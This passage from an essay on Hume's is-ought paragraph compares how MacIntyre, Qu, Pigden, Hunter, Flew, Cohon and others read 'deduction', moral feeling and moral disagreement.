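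The philosopher Don Garrett raised a related objection to Qu, suggesting that the moral premise might come from facts about how we use the word "vice". Qu replies that this would assume that people generally "get it right" about morality, which is a moral claim. He allows that some moral claims must be basic, perhaps including "this feeling is morally relevant". Rachel Cohon, who has also written on Hume's ethics, would put the moral element in the second premise. She thinks that for Hume facts about our moral feelings are already moral facts, and that his prohibition covers only moral conclusions derived from reasoning about abstract or causal relations. Either reply would save the prohibition reading, but Hume states neither principle. Just before the is-ought paragraph, he says what we *mean* by calling an action vicious, which on the face of it favours MacIntyre.

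### "Seems" and "vulgar"

Earlier readers took "seems" in "seems altogether inconceivable" as ironic and "deduction" as strict proof. As Botwinick observes, MacIntyre took "seems" literally and "deduction" to mean inference in general. On his reading, Hume says that the step from "is" to "ought" looks inconceivable, perhaps because people expect a strict proof, and asks for someone to explain it.

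Qu shows that Hume's use of "seems" proves little. In the introduction to the *Treatise*, Hume says it "seems evident" to him that the essence of the mind is as unknown to us as that of external bodies, and he clearly thinks it *is* evident. His request for a reason also doesn't mean that he expects to get one. After arguing that neither demonstration nor experience can justify induction, he asks anyone who disagrees to produce the reasoning "in order to be expos'd to our examination", though he doesn't expect a reply. So the sentence fits either reading.

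Botwinick reads the paragraph literally, as saying that no one can reach an evaluative conclusion without a non-factual premise, and thinks MacIntyre ignores this. He finds the same requirement in the footnote on Wollaston, whose argument needs the premise that people should not cause false beliefs. The footnote does show that Hume noticed missing moral premises in other people's arguments. But MacIntyre could accept this and reply that Wollaston had nothing like interest or pleasure to connect his facts to a duty.

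MacIntyre took the "vulgar" systems to be those of popular religious morality. This reading fits the opening of the paragraph, where Hume's imagined author first establishes "the being of a God". It also explains how Hume could reject those systems without rejecting his own, since a preacher who argues directly from God's existence to our duties has said nothing about what human beings want or need.

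Qu objects that "subvert" is then too strong a word. Pointing out that a colleague's paper lacks an argument for one of its premises does not subvert the paper, because the colleague can supply the argument. Qu allows that there might be a special reason why the vulgar systems could never supply theirs, but he finds none in the paragraph. However, Hume offers the paragraph as an addition to "these reasonings", and he had just spent the section arguing that reason cannot discover vice in an action. If those arguments worked, the rationalists could hardly have filled the gap. But Hume aimed the section at rationalists like Clarke and Wollaston and said much less in it about popular religion, which is a problem for MacIntyre.

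### What Hume meant by "deduction"

MacIntyre pointed out that Hume rarely uses the word "deduction" or related words, and that his usual term for strict proof, "demonstration", does not appear in the is-ought paragraph. He also found Hume using "deduced" for a conclusion from experience in an essay on politics. Hume says there that forms of government have such regular effects that we can sometimes deduce their consequences almost as certainly as in mathematics. Qu also cites the moral *Enquiry*, where Hume describes his experimental method as "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances".

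Pigden defends the strict sense. In *Charles Pigden*, a summary of his research, he recounts that a debate with the philosopher Annette Baier about what the word meant in eighteenth-century English helped lead him to Drummond's logic lectures. His main example from Hume is a passage in Book 1 about where we get the idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect. Hume calls his conclusions there "evident deductions" from principles he has already established. Pigden gives three reasons for thinking Hume means strict deductions: Locke used "evident" to distinguish demonstrative deductions from others, Hume calls the argument "perfectly unanswerable", and one can set it out as a valid deduction.

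Qu disputes all three of Pigden's points. First, if Hume needed the word "evident" to mark a strict deduction, then "deduction" on its own, as in the is-ought paragraph, covers every kind of deduction, which is the opposite of what Pigden wants to show. Second, Hume's essay on divorce uses "unanswerable" for three objections that nobody would call demonstrations, one of them about the welfare of the children. Third, almost any argument becomes valid if we add enough premises.

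Qu also thinks the reasoning in Book 1 is plainly of the probable kind, because Hume rules out possible sources of the idea until only one is left. Qu compares him to a woman who finds a bowl broken and concludes that her daughter did it, since her husband was out and the dog cannot open cupboards. Hume's conclusion is also about what causes an idea, and he held that we can always conceive of a cause being different, which rules out a demonstration.

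Pigden's last argument, which he finds "quite decisive", rests on Hume's word "inconceivable". Pigden says Hume would not have found it inconceivable for facts to make a moral conclusion merely probable, so Hume must have been talking about strict proof. Qu answers that some merely probable inferences are also inconceivable. Nobody can see how "2 + 2 = 4" could make it likely that Jill is a doctor, because it is the wrong kind of premise.

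In Hume's time, "deduce" could also mean to trace something back to its source, which is roughly what Macbeth thinks Hume does with our moral judgements. Qu rules out this sense in the is-ought paragraph because it is not inconceivable to trace a moral belief back to facts. The evidence from Hume's own writing favours MacIntyre and Qu. Watts and Drummond show that a strict sense was available, but they don't show that Hume used it here.

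### Qu's wider ban

Qu accepts MacIntyre's point that Hume's "deduction" means any inference, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. If the word is that broad, then Hume says that *every* kind of inference from "is" to "ought" seems inconceivable. Most defenders of the prohibition reading had taken him to ban only strict deductions, so facts might still make a moral conclusion probable. Qu argues that Hume rules that out too, as Nicholas Sturgeon had argued in 2001.

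The paragraph's last clause supports him because it denies that reason perceives vice and virtue, whereas a ban on strict deduction alone would leave probable reasoning untouched. Qu suggests that Hume might have had Wollaston and Hobbes in mind as moralists who used probable reasoning. Wollaston let us rely on the senses to tell right from wrong, so long as reason did not contradict them, and Hobbes based his moral philosophy on facts about what life would be like without government.

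Qu models the argument on Hume's treatment of induction. There Hume asks what could justify the principle that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. He considers demonstrative and probable arguments, finds that neither will do, and concludes that no argument can. Qu reconstructs the is-ought paragraph in the same way:

1. Every legitimate argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. *Ought* expresses a relation entirely different from the one that *is* expresses.
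3. No demonstrative argument can lead from one relation to an entirely different one.
4. No probable argument can do so either.
5. Therefore, no legitimate argument leads from *is* statements alone to an *ought*.

The second premise is Hume's own, though he does not defend it in the paragraph. Qu suggests that Hume may have had in mind his earlier claim that moral judgements move us and conclusions of reason do not. In support of the third premise, Qu points out that we can conceive of any moral claim being true or false whatever the facts are, while a demonstration has to make the opposite of its conclusion inconceivable.

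The fourth premise depends on a principle that goes beyond what Hume says. Hume holds that probable reasoning assumes that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Qu widens this into a resemblance between an argument's premises and its conclusion. "Jill has been donating money, therefore Jill will donate money" meets this requirement because both statements are about matters of fact, even if they concern different times, but an inference from "is" to "ought" does not. Qu thinks the wider principle only helps his opponents, since such an inference would be even less likely to succeed under the original one.

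Qu accepts that if *is* and *ought* are entirely different, Hume cannot infer an *is* from an *ought* any more than an *ought* from an *is*. This consequence is uncomfortable because it would rule out the principle that "ought" implies "can", which several scholars attribute to Hume.

In drawing the parallel with induction, Qu assumes that Hume was denying that any legitimate argument supports the principle behind it. Other scholars think Hume was only describing how we come to rely on that principle, through habit rather than argument. If they are right, the same pattern in the is-ought paragraph would support only the milder conclusion that our moral judgements come from feeling rather than reasoning, which MacIntyre could accept.

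Qu's argument also has to account for an ordinary moral experience. Someone who has felt blame at every cruel act so far will expect to feel it at the next one, and Hume would accept that expectation. Whether this person may also infer that the next cruel act will be vicious depends on what "vicious" adds to the facts about blame. If it adds something entirely different, as Qu thinks, the inference needs a moral premise about the earlier acts. If calling them vicious only reports the blame, the premises and the conclusion are all matters of fact, and the inference does not move from "is" to "ought".

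## Hunter's reading: moral judgements as statements about feeling

Geoffrey Hunter (1962), in *Hume on is and Ought*, argued that for Hume a moral judgement is a statement about feeling. He begins by denying that Hume meant that statements about what people ought to do can never follow from purely factual ones. He lists those he is contradicting, among them Hare, Nowell-Smith, A. J. Ayer, Antony Flew and a guide to philosophy published by *The Observer*. He credits the idea for his reading to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

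Hunter's main evidence is Hume's remark, just before the is-ought paragraph, that when you call an action vicious, "you mean nothing but" that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Whether you have that feeling is a question of fact. Hunter thinks Hume would analyse every moral judgement this way. On this view, as Tsukazaki explains in *ヒュームの‘Is-Ought' Passageについて*, an "ought" statement is really an "is" statement.

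Hume's sentence is about the word "vicious", though, while the is-ought paragraph is about *ought*. Most commentators assume that Hume's *ought* covers moral evaluations in general. Qu names W. D. Falk (1976) as one of the few who say so explicitly, and Annette Baier as an exception, since she restricts *ought* to voluntary actions. The paragraph supports Falk's view, because Hume moves from *ought* to vice and virtue as if they were the same subject. Hunter can also use Hume's later remark that we say we are obliged to do something when neglecting it displeases us in a certain way.

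Hunter and MacIntyre agree that Hume allows the step from "is" to "ought". MacIntyre thinks Hume needs something to connect the two, such as wants or common interest, and MacIntyre's reading requires taking "deduction" loosely. Hunter thinks the "ought" statement is already a statement of fact, so he needs no connection and can accept that "deduction" means strict proof.

### Translating "vicious"

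Suppose a man beats his servant for breaking a cup, and Anna, who sees it, says that what he did was vicious. On Hunter's reading she means "Because of my nature, I feel blame when I contemplate what he did." The argument for her judgement is then:

1. The man beat his servant for breaking a cup.
2. Because of her nature, Anna feels blame when she contemplates what he did.
3. Therefore, what he did was vicious (as Anna uses the word).

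The conclusion follows strictly, because it only restates the second premise. But it does not follow from the first premise without the second, even if we add more facts about the man, the servant or God. An author who looks for vice in those facts will find the step to *ought* inconceivable, but he can easily make it once he includes the fact about Anna's feeling.

Anyone who knows this argument's second premise already knows its conclusion, so the inference that leads to the second premise is more useful. Someone who has noticed that people generally feel blame at cruelty can infer from the beating that Anna probably feels it too. This is ordinary probable reasoning about cause and effect, and Hume could use it throughout Book 3 without breaking any rule about *ought*.

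Tsukazaki doubts that Hume could accept this. Hume says the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason, but he also thinks reason reaches conclusions about matters of fact. If moral judgements were statements of fact, reason could reach them too. One answer, suggested by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Hume does not trace every belief to reason, since some come directly from the senses. Anna does not have to infer that she feels blame. A friend might infer it from her expression, but he would only be learning about Anna, not yet judging the beating himself.

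Tsukazaki's other objections concern the wording of Hume's paragraph. Following R. D. Broiles, who wrote a book on Hume's moral philosophy, he argues that if *ought* expresses a relation "entirely different" from the others, it is more natural to think that no one can deduce it from them. Hunter can reply that "the others" are relations between objects, and that a feeling in the person judging is entirely different from those. This reply also fits the end of the paragraph, where Hume denies that vice and virtue rest "merely on the relations of objects".

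Hunter had more difficulty explaining the word "subvert". According to Tsukazaki, Hunter argued in his original paper that earlier moralists had failed to explain a step that Hume could explain. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that Hume expects attention to this step to subvert the moralists' systems, and that leaving a sound step unexplained does not subvert a system. Hunter amended his account in reply but kept his main claim that, for Hume, an "ought" statement is a kind of factual statement.

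Hunter's main claim can survive Williams's point. Clarke, for example, thought the same moral truths bind God and every other rational being, whatever their feelings, so he could not have repaired his system by adopting Hume's translation of "vicious". If "vicious" reports a human feeling, Clarke's system is false, not merely incomplete.

### Reporting a feeling and expressing one

Flew, one of the philosophers on Hunter's list, replied in 1963 that Hunter had overstated his case. According to Flew, Hume's central insight was that moral judgements state neither necessary truths nor facts about the world around us, and that, in Hume's words, "all morality depends upon our sentiments".

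Hunter could accept almost all of this, since Anna's feeling is not part of the world around her. Hunter and Flew disagree about what "depends" means. Hunter takes Anna to be *reporting* her blame, as she might tell a doctor that her arm hurts. Flew takes her to be *expressing* it, which is closer to crying out and, unlike a report, cannot be true or false. If Flew is right, no moral judgement follows from statements of fact, and defenders of the prohibition reading were right to take "seems altogether inconceivable" as an understatement.

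Flew relied on an appendix to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume says there that once we know all the facts of a case, reason has nothing more to do. The blame that follows is "not a speculative proposition or affirmation, but an active feeling or sentiment". His example is the emperor Nero, who had Agrippina killed knowing that she was his mother. In Hume's view, we express detestation of Nero because we feel something that he had stopped feeling, not because we noticed a relation that he missed.

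The *Treatise* also contains evidence for Flew. Hume argues that passions cannot be true or false. That argument would apply to moral judgements if they were passions, and in the next section of Book 3 he comes close to saying that they are. In a passage that Chamberlain quotes in *Hume's emotivist theory of moral judgements*, Hume says of our response to a good character that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration". He adds that we do not infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us, though on Hunter's reading that inference would be sound.

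But Hume did not consistently deny that a moral judgement affirms something. In the is-ought paragraph, he says that *ought* expresses "some new relation or affirmation". In the sentence Hunter relies on, Hume writes that you mean *that* you have a feeling, and the word "that" introduces a statement. Pigden, who also rejects Flew's reading, points out that Hume compares vice with colour, and that nobody thinks Hume denied that statements about colour can be true. Pigden himself thinks that for Hume, moral facts are facts about what we are disposed to feel.

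Flew conceded that Hume's emotivism was less clear than that of twentieth-century emotivists, and that Hume cared more about psychological and social facts than about logical analysis. That seems right, and it is a problem for Hunter's reading too. Hume wanted to know what happens in us when we condemn Nero, and he may never have asked whether the words "Nero was vicious" report the feeling or express it.

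### When two people disagree

Suppose Ben, an old friend of the man who beat his servant, tells Anna that the beating was not vicious. If each of them is reporting a feeling, Anna is saying that she feels blame and Ben is saying that he does not. Both statements can be true, so Anna can accept Ben's without changing her mind. Yet they plainly think they disagree.

Hunter raised this difficulty himself, and Botwinick considers it very serious. Flew's version partly shares it. If Anna and Ben are only expressing feelings, they do not contradict each other, because neither has said anything true or false. Flew can at least say that their attitudes conflict, as when one person boos and another cheers.

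Hume could still have held a theory with this defect, but he had noticed that our feelings differ more than our moral judgements do. We sympathise most with people who are close to us or like us, but our opinion of a person's character does not change when he moves further away. We also admire a generous man locked in a prison where his generosity helps nobody. Hume's explanation is that we judge from "some common point of view", from which a character may look the same to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we do this by setting aside our own interests and sympathising with the people who deal directly with the person we are judging. We also ignore accidents, such as the prison, that prevent a trait from having its usual effects.

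Ben would therefore have to set his friendship aside and consider what it is like to be the servant. This suggests another translation of "vicious": "Anyone who contemplated what he did from the common point of view would feel blame." Anna affirms this and Ben denies it, so they now contradict each other. Ben may be wrong about the beating even if he is right about his own feelings.

The new translation is still a statement of fact, provided that we can describe the common point of view without using moral words, as Hume seems to do. Hunter could have drawn on the *Enquiry*'s definition of virtue, which he quotes in a footnote and which refers to "a spectator". But in the sentence his case rests on, Hume says that *you* have the feeling. Hunter can either stay close to that sentence and fail to explain the disagreement, or explain it by bringing in a spectator whom the sentence does not mention.

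Hume's remarks on correcting our judgements favour the spectator reading. He says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least "our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". Ben might still feel no blame towards his friend but call the beating vicious because he has come to see that an impartial person would blame his friend. If "vicious" reported Ben's own feeling, he would be saying something false, but Hume evidently thinks he would be speaking correctly.

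Hume also found the common point of view hard to reach. Yalden-Thomson (1978), in *Hume's View of ‘Is-ought’*, cites a letter of August 1760 to Sir Alexander Dick, in which Hume says he has always tried to bring himself to an impartial state of mind but is "yet uncertain" how far he has succeeded. If a moral judgement only reported the speaker's present feeling, Hume would not have needed to try to be impartial.

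However, appealing to a spectator removes the difficulty only if spectators agree. Suppose Anna and Ben both reach the common point of view and know all the facts, but Anna feels blame and Ben does not. Then it is false that anyone in that position would feel blame, so Anna is mistaken even though she has done everything Hume asks. If we instead translate her judgement as a statement about spectators *like Anna*, the original problem returns. Hume relied on people being much the same. In the *Enquiry* he says that moral verdicts depend on a feeling that nature has made "universal in the whole species". His account of moral disagreement therefore depends on a claim about human beings that might turn out to be false.

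### Hudson's anthology

W. D. Hudson collected the papers by Hunter and Flew, along with the earlier ones, in *The Is-Ought Question* (1969), which became the standard place to read them. Hudson's subtitle called the question "the Central Problem in Moral Philosophy". The part on the interpretation of Hume follows his introduction and contains MacIntyre's paper, Atkinson's reply, Hunter's paper, Flew's reply, Hunter's rejoinder and Hudson's own 1964 paper. Nine years after the anthology appeared, Yalden-Thomson still cited other interpreters from it where he could.

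The rest of the book is about whether anyone can get from "is" to "ought". It includes an attempt to reduce "ought" to "is", attempts to derive "ought" from "is", as Black and Searle had tried to do in 1964, and a part called "Description and Evaluation". This arrangement suits Hunter's reading particularly well, because if "ought" statements already state facts about feeling, then Hume belongs with the philosophers who reduce "ought" to "is" and doesn't need to derive one from the other. The arrangement also encourages readers to treat the interpretation of Hume as an introduction to the modern problem, which may not have been Hume's.

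In *Fact and Moral Value*, a paper of the same year, Hudson describes moral philosophers who thought their main job was to put up "warning notices along the edge of the is-ought gap". They would have insisted that "This is God's will but it ought not to be done" makes sense, however bizarre it sounds. Hunter's Hume could agree that the sentence makes sense, because a person can feel blame towards something that he believes God wills.

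Hudson's own view of Hume is less clear. He thought that Hume's moral arguments contain an unstated moral premise, which kept him close to the prohibition reading. But Yalden-Thomson quotes him as saying that in Hume moral judgements are "statements of objective, non-natural fact", and finds this difficult to understand. "Non-natural" was G. E. Moore's word for a property, such as goodness, that neither natural science nor psychology can study. The term fits Hume badly, because Hume thinks we find the vice of a murder in our own sentiment.

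### Starting from Hume's moral theory

Hunter and Flew disagreed partly about how much weight to give the pages before the paragraph. Hunter complained that defenders of the prohibition reading treated the paragraph as if it stood on its own. Flew answered that it *was* an isolated addendum. D. F. Henze sided with Hunter on this question after MacIntyre's paper was reprinted in 1971. In *Hume, Treatise, III, i, 1*, Henze (1973) warned against "permitting a tailpiece to wag the body of the chapter", if not the whole of Book 3. He wanted to examine "these reasonings", the arguments to which Hume says he is adding his observation. He also pointed out that Nowell-Smith's free paraphrase of the paragraph changed Hume's "human affairs" to "human nature".

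Tsukazaki also reads the paragraph in this way, so the reading does not by itself favour Hunter. Tsukazaki bases the interpretation on Hume's theory of motives. On this account, reason is inactive and morality moves us, so *is* statements express something that cannot move us and *ought* statements express something that can. No one can therefore derive an *ought* statement from an *is* statement. When Hume explains why people follow the rules of justice, according to Tsukazaki, he is giving the motives that cause them to do so, not trying to prove that they should.

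According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Capaldi argues that Hume distinguishes moral feelings from moral judgements. On this view, Flew is right that the feeling of blame cannot be true or false, and Hunter is right that the judgement is a factual one about such feelings. This explains why Hume can call blame "an active feeling" in one place and say in another what we mean by "vicious". But Hume does not draw the distinction clearly, and when he says that the feeling *constitutes* our praise, he seems to leave no room for a separate judgement.

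Chamberlain relies on that remark in a recent defence of the emotivist reading. On Hume's theory of ideas, a moral belief would have to be a fainter copy of a moral feeling. Chamberlain argues that thinking about a harmful character always produces the feeling itself, and that nobody can have the feeling and its fainter copy in mind at once. A moral belief therefore never forms. Moral feelings are usually calm, so we mistake them for beliefs.

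Don Garrett argued that Hume must allow for moral beliefs, since someone could learn from *The New York Times* that Mother Teresa was virtuous, much as one can learn from another person that a box is red. Chamberlain replies that we can learn from the newspaper what she was like, but we judge her virtuous only when we feel approval. Chamberlain explains well why Hume never speaks of moral beliefs, but his explanation works less well for people like Ben, who correct their language when their feelings will not change.

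Rachel Cohon extends the comparison with colour. She thinks we get the idea of vice by feeling disapproval, as we get the idea of red by seeing it, and can then use that idea to form beliefs. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there and what kind ought there be?*, quote her conclusion that our grasp of what vice and virtue fundamentally are "is not acquired by inferring". Someone who had never seen a colour could not work out from facts about light what red looks like. But someone who has seen red can infer that a box in the next room is red, and someone who has felt blame can similarly infer that an absent tyrant is vicious.

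Sturgeon and Qu think Hume's paragraph rules out even probable inferences from "is" to "ought". If so, his own inferences from what people feel to what is virtuous seem to break the rule, unless facts about moral feeling are already moral facts, as Cohon thinks. Her reading therefore keeps much of what Hunter wanted, since it also lets Hume argue from facts about feeling to moral conclusions.

Hume's paragraph fits Cohon's account less well. The writers he complains about are adults setting out systems of morality, who presumably learned long ago what vice and virtue are. He is surprised that they switch to *ought* partway through an argument without giving a reason. Cohon can point to the last clause, where Hume says that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue. But if he was thinking only of how we first come to make that distinction, he chose an odd example, because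 these writers could have always had the right feelings and still owed him an explanation of their *ought*.
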